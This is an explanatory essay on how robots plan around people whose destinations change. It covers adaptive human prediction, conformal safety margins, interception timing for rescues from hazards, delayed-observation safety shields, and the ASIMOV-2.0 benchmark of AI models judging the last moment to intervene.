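Replanning whenever people move can also make it hard for those nearby to predict where the robot will go. Lo, Alkoby and Stone explain in *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces* that standard planners treat the free space around the robot as fixed. When people move, the best path changes, and a robot that keeps switching to the newest one moves erratically. Each plan also responds to where people are now, not to where they will be when the robot arrives.

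### Predictions that widen when they fail

Even a planner that allows for switching needs a list of possible destinations. If the person turns towards somewhere that isn't on the list, Bayes' formula still picks the listed destination that fits least badly. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, dealt with this by making the robot estimate how well its own model of the person is working. They started from a standard formula for people who usually take the best step:

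P(step) = exp(β × Q(step)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s)), summed over all possible steps s.

Q is minus the distance the person would walk if they took that step and then went straight to their destination. β (beta) determines how closely the person sticks to the best route. If it is zero, they choose steps at random, and if it is very large, they always choose the best one. Researchers traditionally treat β as a measure of the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of the robot's confidence in its model. The robot updates its estimate of β with Bayes' formula after every step.

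In the corridor, with distances counted in cells, the nine-to-one ratio corresponds to a β of about 1.1. The person then has a 66% chance of being four cells closer to A after four steps. If β is 0.05, the chance is 8%, and the prediction spreads in both directions.

Suppose A is the only goal in the planner's model and these two values of β start out equally likely. After five steps towards A, the higher value has a probability of 94%. Two steps back reduce that to 40%. The planner therefore reacts about as fast as the one that allows for switching, without needing B on its list of goals. But the update only makes its prediction of where the person is going less certain and doesn't identify the new goal.

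A long, regular walk would also make this planner slow to react. After twenty steps towards A, the person would have to take seven contrary steps before the lower value of β became the more likely one. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the probabilities of the different values closer to equal after each step, which gives older observations less weight. When there are several known destinations, their method can estimate β and the destination together.

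Their robot was a small quadcopter that had to cross a room without coming too close to a walking person. It rejected any path where the estimated chance of a collision exceeded 1% at any point. This is optimistic because it treats a path as only as risky as its worst moment. A path with ten moments at 0.9% each would pass, although the total risk could be almost 9%. The researchers relied on constant replanning to correct for this.

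They recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared their method with two that kept β fixed, at 0.05 and 10 respectively.

When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods did about equally well. In the second setting, people had to walk around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the person.

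The third setting is closest to a change of destination. People walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals. All three methods kept similar distances from the person, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. Adjusting the confidence improved both safety and speed around the spill, but only speed when the destination was unknown. The walks were prerecorded, so the people could not react to the robot.

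*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that needs no theory of why people move. It puts a circle around each predicted position, then increases the radius if the person ends up outside the circle and shrinks it a little if they end up inside. To contain 90% of positions in the long run, the radius has to grow nine times as much after a miss as it shrinks after a hit.

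The researchers trained a simulated robot to cross a 12-by-12-metre space with 20 people in it. The training limited how far the robot could intrude into the circles, so the problem was a constrained MDP. The researchers then changed how the people behaved. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision. CrowdNav++ is one of the best earlier methods based on reinforcement learning.

| Crowd | Circles around a learned prediction | Circles around a straight-line prediction | CrowdNav++ |
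|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| One person in five walks at up to 2 m/s | 12.8% | 12.8% | 26.7% |
| People follow a different movement model | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.5% |
| People walk in tight groups | 5.7% | 5.4% | 18.1% |

The straight-line predictor assumes that people keep their current velocity, yet with the circles it did about as well as a neural network. In these tests, knowing how far to trust a prediction seems to have mattered more than making a better one. The extra safety slowed the robot. With the learned predictor, it took 17.5 seconds to reach its goal in the familiar crowd, compared with 15.0 for CrowdNav++.

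Yao and colleagues illustrate one run in which a person suddenly changes direction, the circles grow as the predictions fail, and the robot moves out of the way. But a circle grows only after a prediction has failed, so if the person has been walking predictably, it is smallest just before an unexpected turn. The robot collides with hurried walkers at more than four times the normal rate, which suggests that it sometimes has too little time to adjust.

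### Every possible move, and the robot that freezes

A planner can prepare for everything the person could do instead of predicting what they will do. A person in the middle of a 7×7 board can reach every cell within six moves. If the robot must never plan to be in a cell that the person could occupy at the same moment, every plan of six or more moves breaks the rule, even a plan to stand still.

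Probabilistic predictions lead to the same result if they are spread over enough cells. If the robot has no idea where the person will be on the 7×7 board, each of the 49 cells has a 2% chance of containing the person, and a 1% collision limit like that of Fisac and colleagues rules out all of them. A confident prediction leaves most of the board free, even if it is wrong. Lowering the robot's confidence after the person does something unexpected makes it more cautious, but can also leave it with no permitted path.

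This is the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause described in a 2010 paper on navigation in dense crowds. Lo, Alkoby and Stone illustrate it with a stream of people that momentarily blocks every path to a robot's goal. Gaps would open as the robot approached, but a planner that treats the crowd as fixed cannot account for them, so it finds no path.

A frozen robot, like one that halts whenever people come near, protects nobody from other hazards. The worst-case assumption also makes a robot with a protective constraint stop everyone near lava, as the First Law did. If the assumption applies to both constraints, the robot must enter people's paths and also stay away from them.

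Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, relax the avoidance constraint so that it can't leave the robot without a plan. Their planner may violate the constraint, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. The penalty is smaller for violations further in the future, because predictions that far ahead are less reliable. Replacing the limit with a penalty brings back the risk that the planner will choose a path that violates the constraint. Geldenbott and Leung suggest that a designer could add a separate safety filter.

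They also put a cap on the robot's own inconvenience:

(cost of the plan − cost of the ideal plan) / cost of the ideal plan ≤ budget.

The ideal plan is the one the robot would follow if nobody else were there. The cap prevents the robot from giving way indefinitely, but it would be a poor rule for a rescuer. In the earlier pit example, the rescue lengthened the robot's trip from three moves to seven. Measured in moves, that is an inconvenience of 4/3, so a budget of 1 would rule the rescue out.

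### Planning with the wrong idea of people

*Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, by Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, describes a planner that assumes ordinary behaviour most of the time and the worst case only when a collision could occur. To test it with realistic prediction errors, the researchers watched people pass a robot in a public atrium. Some cooperated, others kept well away, and others cut closely in front. The researchers built a simulated pedestrian of each kind, but let the planner assume that everyone was cooperative.

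In 100 trials, the robot's path crossed a single pedestrian's path. The robot normally moved at 0.8 metres per second and slowed to a "safety speed" of 0.3 when it had to.

| Simulated pedestrian | Trials in which the robot slowed to safety speed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, as the planner assumed | 21% | 0.66 s |
| Cautious | 30% | 1.09 s |
| Aggressive | 74% | 1.60 s |

There were no collisions with any of the three, so the wrong model delayed the robot but did not make it unsafe. The researchers then ran 20 harder trials with three pedestrians of randomly chosen kinds. A planner that always planned for the worst case was delayed by 4.95 seconds on average, and theirs by 3.22 seconds. A third planner, which relied on the cooperative model but checked for imminent collisions as it moved, was delayed by 3.35 seconds. None of these planners had a collision. Without the safety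 check, a planner that relied on the cooperative model would have collided in 70% of the trials.

The difference between 3.22 and 3.35 seconds is much smaller than the variation between trials, so a simple last-moment check provided most of the benefit. Planning for critical moments in advance mainly made movement smoother, with 55% fewer unexpected slow-downs.

Here, "no collisions" means that the robot never came within 0.8 metres of a person while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second. Lo, Fernandez and colleagues didn't count slower encounters because people easily avoid slow objects. Even in their worst case, they assumed that a pedestrian's velocity could change by no more than 0.7 metres per second in each second. Someone who walks at 1 metre per second and turns round within a second changes velocity by 2 metres per second, almost three times that limit. The tests are therefore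 good evidence about people who are ruder or more timid than expected, but weak evidence about people who suddenly turn back.

### Ten people on a 40×40 grid

*Human-Risk-Aware Safe Path Planning Based on Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, published in November 2025, describes a robot that chooses one path at the start and follows it to the end, to avoid replanning. The grid represents a warehouse with shelves, and the robot has to cross it from one corner to the opposite one while people walk to their own destinations.

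The planner explores the board by reinforcement learning and generates many possible paths. It then removes near-duplicates, which reduced 136 paths to 22 on a 10×10 board. Next, it simulates the people's walks 2,000 times from their starting positions and counts how often someone occupies each cell at each time step. It uses these counts to assign a risk to each cell at each step, and the robot takes the path with the lowest total risk.

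At each step, the simulated people could move in one of four directions or wait. They favoured moves that brought them closer to their destinations but sometimes made others, and they ignored the robot. A conflict occurred when the robot and a person were in the same cell or swapped cells. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal within 80 steps and without a conflict. The shortest route took 78 steps, so the robot had only two steps to spare for waiting or detours.

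The table gives averages over 100 runs with ten people. The comparison methods were A* with an added penalty for conflicts, an ordinary MDP planner, and RRT, which searches by growing a random tree.

| Planner | Conflicts per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk path | 0.42 | 70% |
| Ordinary MDP planner | 0.93 | 41% |
| A* | 1.39 | 36% |
| RRT | 1.60 | 32% |

With two people on the board, the lowest-risk planner succeeded every time. Its advantage with ten people was large, but all the runs used the same starting positions and destinations, so another layout might give different figures.

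The study does not test what happens when a person changes destination. The planner had each person's fixed destination, and only the exact routes were uncertain. The study describes a single model of human movement, so the planner presumably predicted people's movements with the same rule that generated them. Even with that advantage, three in ten runs failed.

If someone changed destination halfway, the predicted risks for that person would be wrong from then on, and this robot would not detect the change because it never checks again. A robot that recalculated the risk map every few steps could still use it, although the researchers already describe the amount of computation as relatively high.

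### Noticing the switch itself

The methods so far adjust probabilities or margins gradually. A planner could instead detect when its current model of the person no longer explains their behaviour. The observer in Pöppel and Kopp's *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2018) switches between simple models of a person when the person's behaviour becomes too surprising. On data from people finding their way under uncertainty, it inferred their states of mind better than a full Bayesian model did, and with less computation.

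The standard measure of surprise is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to what happened. In the corridor, an expected step has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a contrary one 3.3 bits. A robot could discard its old evidence when the surprise over the last two steps totals more than, say, 6 bits, which would take two contrary steps in a row.

Ghose and colleagues developed a more elaborate detector for a robot that helps a person cook. The robot has a model of 30 recipes and many ways of carrying out each one. It tracks several subsets of the person's past actions and checks whether at least one still fits a recipe. If none does, it treats the person as having switched recipes. It then searches for past actions that are also useful for a new recipe, starting with those that many recipes share. For example, chopped fruit is as useful in a parfait as in a smoothie, so the robot doesn't have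 to discard every action it recorded before the switch.

The robot also tries to make the person's intentions easier to read by doing the tasks that many recipes share, which leaves the person with the more revealing ones. In the researchers' street example, a guide robot leads a pedestrian to junctions where the choice of street rules out most destinations. On a grid with lava, a robot could similarly keep the routes to safe destinations clear early on, so that people turn toward their destinations sooner.

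They tested the method in simulation on all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, with the person switching from the first to the second at a random point. They mainly compared it with a Bayesian method that allows for switching, like the second planner in the corridor. When people switched, the new method settled on the correct recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps, even when 10% of the simulated person's actions were mistakes. Two methods designed for fixed goals did worse.

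In a single demonstration with a physical robot, one of the researchers switched from making a smoothie to making a parfait. The new method detected the change soon after the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, while the Bayesian method had trouble detecting it until the final step.

This detector would be hard to adapt to a grid. It takes 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action, which is acceptable when a person and a robot take turns in a kitchen but not when someone is walking towards a hazard. It also assumes that nobody waits or repeats an action, but people on a grid do both.

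A single step is also weaker evidence of a changed goal than a single action in the cooking example. Adding chocolate can rule out a salad, because chocolate doesn't belong in one. But a person who steps away from the lava may still be heading for it and only walking around an obstacle.

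## How much time the robot has to intervene

In the ten-cell corridor, a planner that allowed for changes of destination detected the danger when the person was six cells from the lava, while one that assumed a fixed destination detected it only at two cells. Whether either warning comes early enough depends on how far away the robot is, how fast it moves and how long it takes to react.

### The interception condition

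Suppose a person walks straight towards a lava cell, and the robot gets an alarm when a move brings the person to D cells from it. As before, the person moves first on each turn, the robot replies, and each moves one cell. The last safe cell on the path is the one next to the lava. The robot must be standing there before the person arrives, so its last chance to step in comes when the person is two cells from the lava. The robot replies once at every distance from D down to 2, which gives it D − 1 steps. If r is the number of steps from the robot to the last safe cell, it can prevent the fall when

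r ≤ D − 1.

If both moved at the same moment, the robot would have one step fewer.

The earlier example with the pit fits this condition. The person's first move left them three cells from the pit, so the limit was two steps. The robot that started at (4, 1) was two steps from the cell it had to block, and the one that started at (5, 1) was three steps away and arrived too late.

The robot could also block a cell further up the path. It has D − k steps to reach the cell k cells from the lava. If it can reach any such cell in time, it can also reach the last safe cell in time, because it can walk on ahead of the person at the same speed. Checking the last safe cell is therefore enough to tell whether the robot can block the person anywhere on the path.

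The robot must be within five steps of the last safe cell if the alarm comes at six cells, and within three if it comes at four. The number of starting positions from which it can make the rescue shrinks faster than the number of steps. On a 15×15 board with one lava cell in the middle and a person approaching along the lava's row, the robot could be in any of 223 cells. It can make the rescue from 57 of them if the alarm comes at six cells, but from only 21 if it comes at four.

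Alvarez and colleagues used the same two distances for low and high danger, but their danger levels depended only on the person's position. The condition suggests that the robot's position matters just as much. A robot that is r steps from the last safe cell needs its alarm by the time the person is r + 1 cells from the lava. A fixed threshold of six cells is too late for a robot eight steps away. A robot two steps away could wait until the person is three cells from the lava, and by then some people with safe destinations would have turned away.

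The condition also assumes that the robot knows which cell the person will step from. Suppose the lava is at (4, 4) and the person is at (3, 3). They can reach the lava through (4, 3) or (3, 4), and the robot can block only one of these cells. If the person moves to the other, the only cell left to block is the lava. The robot has to stop the person before they reach (3, 3) or guess which way they will go, however fast it is.

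### Delay and speed

Each turn the robot spends sensing, computing or gathering more evidence removes one step from its reach. A faster robot covers more ground in each of the remaining turns. If it makes v steps for every step the person makes, and L is the delay in turns, it can prevent the fall when

r ≤ v × (D − 1 − L).

The table gives the maximum number of steps the robot can be from the last safe cell. Zero means it must already be standing there.

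| Alarm distance | Equal speed, no delay | Equal speed, one turn's delay | Equal speed, two turns' delay | Twice as fast, no delay | Twice as fast, two turns' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cells | 5 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 cells | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 cells | 1 | 0 | Too late | 2 | Too late |

At equal speed, an alarm that triggers at six cells with a two-turn delay is no better than one that triggers at four cells without delay. When there is no delay, doubling the robot's speed helps more than raising the alarm threshold from four cells to six, and it causes no extra false alarms. But a faster robot does more damage if it collides with someone, so increasing its speed makes the avoidance constraint harder to satisfy.

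A robot slower than the person has to check every cell on the person's path, because it may be unable to reach the last safe cell in time even if it is already standing in the person's way earlier on the path.

Walking in the wrong direction is worse than waiting. At equal speed, the robot loses one step of reach for each turn it waits, but two for each step it takes the wrong way, because it also has to walk back. This is why indecision was so damaging for the laboratory robot that turned back and forth between two stand-ins.

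Delay is easy to overlook when a turn has no fixed length. Suppose each cell is half a metre wide and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, crossing a cell in about 0.3 seconds. A robot that takes one second to react then loses just over three steps. An alarm four cells before the lava is useless, and one at six cells leaves a robot of equal speed with a reach of one step. The cloud models that Bajrami and colleagues tested typically took at least 3.7 seconds to respond, or about 12 steps. With that delay, even a robot only one step away would need its alarm 14 cells, or 7 metres, before the lava.

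Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the same problem for robots in general. The surroundings keep changing while the robot senses and computes, so a well-chosen target can be out of date before the robot starts to move. One remedy is to carry out the current plan while computing the next one. The designer then has to decide when the robot should replace its current plan in response to a new observation.

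### Two humanoids on a three-metre floor

The same test applies to physical robots, with travel times instead of steps. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two NAO humanoids in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One stood in for a person and walked towards one of two small tables, which the experimenters had labelled dangerous. The other was the rescuer, and it reconsidered its options about once a second while four overhead cameras tracked both robots. Each robot stopped if it came within 0.5 metres of the other, so the rescuer could stop the stand-in without reaching an exact spot.

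The stand-in's top speed was about 0.03 metres per second, and the rescuer's was about 0.08. The experimenters deliberately made the rescuer faster so that it could intercept from farther away. At those speeds, the rescuer could start more than two and a half times as far from a meeting point as the stand-in and still get there first.

The rescuer considered five destinations, which were the two tables and three evenly spaced points on the stand-in's predicted path. It discarded any point it could not reach before the stand-in. In one run that Vanderelst and Winfield illustrate, this removed the point closest to the stand-in and left four options to simulate. The rescuer's ethical layer enforced the best option only if it scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This margin kept small measurement errors from changing the rescuer's course and delaying it.

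The plots show five runs of each of four experiments. In the rescue experiment, the robot stopped the stand-in and then continued to its own goal. It did the same when the stand-in had ordered it to go to the safe table at the start. The robot came closer to the danger than the stand-in did, which is hard to avoid when it can stop someone only by getting in front of them.

Bremner and colleagues later used the same type of robot and an arena of the same size. The stand-in moved at about 0.02 metres per second and the rescuer at about 0.04. Their robot also reconsidered about once a second, a rate they found by trial to be fast enough for it to react without overloading its controller. They chose the three meeting points differently. The first was the earliest point on the stand-in's path that the rescuer could reach in time, and the other two were evenly spaced further along. They describe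 one trial of each experiment, which they call representative of several, and give no success rates.

Both sets of trials are good evidence that the method can work, but the stand-ins were too slow to test the effect of delay. With half-metre cells and a stand-in moving at 0.02 metres per second, a one-second cycle sets the rescuer back by only 0.04 of a step.

### A longer wait, closer to the danger

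In the basic rescue trial, the robot chose the earliest meeting point. That point and the middle one both kept the stand-in far enough from danger, but the earliest kept the robot safer. It also left almost no time to spare, since it was the first point the robot could reach in time. The simulation's estimate of the walking time was wrong, and the robot met the stand-in from the side instead of the front. The rescue still succeeded because the robot corrected its target on every cycle.

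Bremner and colleagues then added two rules that apply only when Asimov's three laws don't settle the choice. If the person is far from danger, the robot picks the point where it will wait longest for the person to arrive. If the person is close to danger, the robot picks the shortest walk, because a walking NAO sometimes falls over. Their trial tested the first of these rules.

The rescuer usually waits longest at meeting points near the danger. Moving the meeting point a metre further along the path adds 50 seconds to the stand-in's travel time but at most 25 seconds to the rescuer's. Each metre therefore adds at least 25 seconds of waiting, which can make up for errors in the predicted travel times. With the new rule, the rescuer chose the middle point and was on the path in front of the stand-in when they met, but they met much closer to the dangerous object.

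The same thing happens on a grid. Suppose the alarm comes at six cells, both agents move at the same speed, and the robot is three cells directly above the last safe cell.

| Meeting cell | Steps the robot needs | Steps it has | Steps to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cells from the lava | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Two cells from the lava | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One cell from the lava | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The robot can lose two steps and still reach the last safe cell, beside the lava, in time, but a single lost step makes it late for the cell two cells from the lava. No other cell on the path gives the robot more time to spare than the last safe cell, so a rule based only on waiting time could always choose that cell. In the laboratory, the limit on how close the person could come to danger prevented this by ruling out the furthest of the three meeting points, where the wait would probably have been longest.

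That limit also differed between the two trials, which makes them hard to compare. To make the new waiting rule work in a small arena, Bremner and colleagues counted a robot as in danger within 0.5 metres of the object instead of 1 metre, and reduced the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. With the old thresholds, the robot would have chosen the earliest point for its own safety before the waiting rule could apply. The new meeting point therefore resulted from both the new rule and the shorter distances.

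Waiting longer protects against timing errors but makes other errors more dangerous. If the map puts the hazard half a metre from its true position, or the person doesn't stop at once, a meeting point beside the hazard leaves no room to correct the mistake. An early meeting point seems better when the hazard's position is uncertain, and a late one when travel times are uncertain.

A late meeting point is also a poor choice if a second person is in danger. Suppose two people set off the alarm at the same moment, each six cells from a different lava cell. The robot walks to the last safe cell on one person's path and waits. By the time that person reaches the robot and stops, the other is beside the lava and it is too late to block them. Meeting the first person earlier would have freed the robot sooner.

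### How much a robot can simulate in half a second

Bremner and colleagues used only three meeting points so that comparing plans would not delay the robot. They accept that this simple method is unlikely to find the best plan, and suggest that a learning algorithm could sample the possible plans better. Vanderelst and Winfield cite research on how people switch strategies, in which the best-fitting model was one where people weigh at most two or three alternatives at once.

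The 2014 consequence engine tested far more actions, about 30 every half second. Each simulation looked about 70 centimetres ahead, according to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014). This distance worked like a danger threshold, because if a stand-in was more than 70 centimetres from the hole, no simulation ran long enough for it to fall, and the engine had no reason to start a rescue. The arena was 220 centimetres long.

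With the same effort, the designer could have simulated ten actions instead of 30 and looked three times as far ahead in each simulation, about 210 centimetres, which is nearly the length of the arena. The robot would have detected danger much sooner but had fewer ways to respond to it. With 100 actions, each simulation would have covered only about 21 centimetres.

If each cycle took a full second, the engine could test twice as many actions or look twice as far ahead, but the robot would respond half a second later. The small laboratory robots moved about 3.5 centimetres in half a second, so the delay would matter little for them, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 80 centimetres in that time.

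For a rescue on a grid, it seems better to spend a fixed planning budget on looking further ahead with a few well-chosen actions than on considering many actions over a short look-ahead. The interception condition already identifies the most useful cell to test, and comparing 30 actions doesn't help if the robot sees the danger too late to intervene.

### The last moment as the solution of a game

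After an early alarm, the robot can continue its own task for as long as it can still get back in time. It has D − 1 − r steps to spare.

Suppose the person is six cells from the lava and the robot is two steps from the last safe cell, with its own goal in the opposite direction. The robot has three steps to spare. One step towards its goal uses two of them, because the robot moves away while the person moves closer, to five cells from the lava. Another step away would make the rescue impossible, but the robot can stand still for one turn. When the person is four cells from the lava, the robot has to head for the last safe cell. If the person turns away before then, the robot never has to come near them. Alvarez and colleagues suggested that a robot could observe a person for as long as that was safe, and the robot can use this calculation to work out how long that is.

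A shield makes the same kind of calculation for a whole board. It checks each action the robot proposes and replaces it only if safety could no longer be guaranteed afterwards. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, explain that a shield that interferes as little as possible has to compute the latest point at which safety can still be enforced. To find it, they treat the problem as a game between the environment and the robot. On each turn the environment moves first, for instance by moving a person, and then the robot chooses an action. The robot loses if the game reaches an unsafe state, which the environment tries to bring about.

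The program can solve such a game by working backwards from the unsafe states. It marks all of these first, then marks every state in which some move by the environment would leave the robot with no action that avoids the marked states. It repeats the second step until it finds nothing more to mark. The robot can stay safe indefinitely from any unmarked state, so the shield allows every action that leads to one and blocks the rest.

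For a person who walks straight towards the lava, this method gives the same interception condition as before. Just after the robot has replied, it has lost if the person is next to the lava. If the person is two cells away at that point, the robot has lost unless it is in the last safe cell. If the person is three cells away, the robot has lost unless it is within one step of that cell, and so on up the path.

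The game is much harder for the robot if the environment can move the person in any direction. A person standing diagonally next to the lava then counts as lost, because the robot can't block both ways in. A shield for rescues would also have to keep people out of those diagonal cells, even people who only want to walk past. The latest moment for a rescue, as computed by solving the game, therefore depends on which of the person's possible moves the designer is willing to rule out.

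### A robot that sees a child too late

Cano Córdoba and colleagues studied a simpler safety rule, under which the robot must never collide with a child. This avoidance constraint does not require the robot to rescue anyone. The robot can satisfy it by keeping away from the child, so it has a good chance of winning even against a child who could go anywhere.

If observations reach the shield two steps late, it has the child's position from two steps ago and the actions the robot has taken since, but not the child's current position. A child who can step in four directions or stand still could be in any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. The shield has to choose an action that is safe for every cell the child could be in.

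The researchers tested this on a grid with four dead ends, where the robot could get trapped. The robot could move up to two cells in a straight line or make a three-cell L-shaped move. The child moved one cell at a time and chased the robot with some randomness. A treasure appeared at a random position, and a new one appeared whenever the robot collected it. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the table gives averages over 100 runs.

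The two shields chose replacements for unsafe actions differently. One preferred positions many moves away from any collision, a property the researchers call robustness. The other preferred positions that would remain safe under the longest delay, which they call controllability.

| Delay in steps | Treasures, robustness | Treasures, controllability | Interventions, robustness | Interventions, controllability |
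|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 33.9 | 107.5 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 114.1 | 106.9 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 122.0 | 122.7 |

With a three-step delay, the robot collected about a third fewer treasures than with no delay. More than half of that loss came with the first step of delay. The shield that prioritized robustness intervened on 4.5% of steps without delay and on 6.1% with a three-step delay. The delay made the child's exact position uncertain, so the shield kept the robot further from the child's last observed position.

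The choice between the two shields mattered little because they selected the same replacement action in most states. The shield that prioritized controllability intervened less often when the delay was short, but it takes more computation to prepare.

The researchers also tested their shields in a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver and pedestrians at a crossing. Each step lasted half a second, and a pedestrian in the model could move up to 1 metre per step in any direction, so after a three-step delay they could be 3 metres from where the car had last observed them. The longer the delay, the earlier the shield braked. Because the model rounded positions and speeds, the simulation sometimes entered states for which the shield had no safe action, but the car never broke the safety rule.

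Most of the computation for this kind of shield happens in advance, so solving the game doesn't slow the car's reactions. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds for a delay of three steps. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the delay. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends the work on delay and adds shields based on probabilities, which are also meant to prevent collisions.

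These results don't carry over directly to rescues. A robot that must avoid a person can make up for late observations by keeping its distance, but one that must protect a person has to stay closer to the path, because each turn of delay reduces its reach by one step. In the treasure game, delay lowers the score, and a protective robot would suffer a similar loss if it stayed near people instead of doing its own work. If it didn't, it would sometimes arrive too late.

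### Asking AI models for the last moment

The interception condition and the game both require a map with a marked hazard. In a kitchen, a robot would have to judge how much time is left from what it sees. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can do this. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, includes 287 short videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. For each video, a model has to give the last moment when intervening could have prevented the injury.

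A video generator produced the 5- to 10-second clips from scenarios based on injury reports from American emergency departments. Five people labelled each clip. The researchers kept a clip only if at least 60% of the raters agreed and the standard deviation of the moments they chose was below one second. They also removed clips that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics.

Google DeepMind gives an example from Gemini Robotics 1.5, an earlier model. Given a video of a child near an electrical outlet, the model identified the risk of electric shock and put the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

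On the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average, and within half a second in 56% of the videos. This is clearly better than always guessing the midpoint of the clip, which would be off by an average of 1.25 seconds in a 5-second clip and 2.5 seconds in a 10-second clip if the correct moments were spread evenly. Its average error is also fairly close to the limit of what the labels can measure, because the raters could differ by nearly a second. The other models varied widely.

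An average error doesn't show whether a model was early or late, which matters in a rescue. A robot that acts 0.75 seconds early may interfere with someone who would have been fine, but if it acts 0.75 seconds late, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second has gone another 1.2 metres. Jindal and colleagues therefore also counted how often the models answered up to half a second before or after the human raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to answer early more often than GPT-5, and early is better than late when the injury is serious.

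The question also asks when a humanoid robot could still have prevented the injury without specifying how far away the robot is or how fast it can move, which the interception condition shows to be essential. The last moment to act comes several seconds earlier for a robot across the room than for one beside the child. The question also assumes that someone gets hurt, whereas a robot watching a live scene has to work out whether anyone will.

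GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury risk less accurately from videos than from written scenarios. All three were more than 90% accurate on the written scenarios. On videos, accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, although they are the ones that could run on a robot without a slow connection to a data centre. In a separate image-based test of whether models respect a robot's physical limits, more thinking time reduced violations, especially for small models. In an emergency, however, thinking time delays the robot's response, so a better answer that takes two seconds longer may be less useful than a rough one that arrives immediately.

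Google has reported progress since then, but mostly on related abilities. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google's robotics models were 10% better than Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks in videos, but it gives no new score for the last moment to intervene. For Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July, Hansen and Xu report an average error of 0.96 seconds in finding when an important event occurs, at four times the speed of much larger models. These events are steps in a task, such as when a robot should stop pouring coffee, so the figure can't be compared with the 0.75 seconds on ASIMOV-2.0, where the model had to judge what someone could still have prevented.

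In July 2026, Parada announced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests models as they direct a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, a model must refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits, ask for help when instructions are unclear, and intervene during critical events. The examples given are protective stops when hardware fails or a person comes too close. Like the halting rule described earlier, these stops protect people only from the robot.

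## Which modelling assumptions cause which failure

The interception condition assumes that the robot can help a person only by blocking their path, and that a blocked person stops. Other planners described earlier rule out all risk, plan only one action ahead, or leave the person's destination out of the state. Each of these assumptions causes a different kind of failure, and relaxing any of them has a drawback.

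### An absolute limit on harm

A constrained MDP can limit the probability of harm instead of the expected cost:

maximise E[total reward] subject to P(harm) ≤ δ.

δ (delta) is the highest probability of harm the designer will accept, and a value of zero makes the rule absolute. If the only possible harm is one person's fall and the fall has a cost of 1, the expected cost equals P(harm), so the two kinds of limit are the same. They differ when costs add up. Suppose the cost is the number of turns a person spends next to lava, with a limit of two turns on average. A plan that causes no such turns in 95% of runs and 40 in the other 5% meets this limit exactly. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study the stricter alternative, a chance constraint, which limits how often the total cost may exceed a set amount. If the total may exceed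 two turns in only 1% of runs, the same plan fails.

Suppose a person is one step from lava and the robot is ten steps away. On the next turn, the person has a 30% chance of stepping into the lava and otherwise walks off to safety. The robot can't get there in time, so P(harm) is 30% under every plan. If δ is below 30%, no plan satisfies the constraint. At 30% or above, every plan does, including those in which the robot ignores the person, so no value of δ helps the robot choose between plans.

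*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the same problem in terms of penalties. A constraint that must hold with certainty acts as an infinite penalty, and a policy that satisfies it exists only for some starting states. From any other state, every action has an infinite penalty, so the planner can't rank them. For example, a plan with a 10% risk of violating the constraint would have the same penalty as one with a 30% risk.

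A planner that accepts some risk can still run out of permitted plans. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2021), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, simulated a self-driving car that limits its probability of hitting a pedestrian. They note that a limit of zero usually makes the car very conservative. With a higher limit, the car may have a permitted plan now and none a moment later.

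### Fallback rules and the charge of abandoning the law

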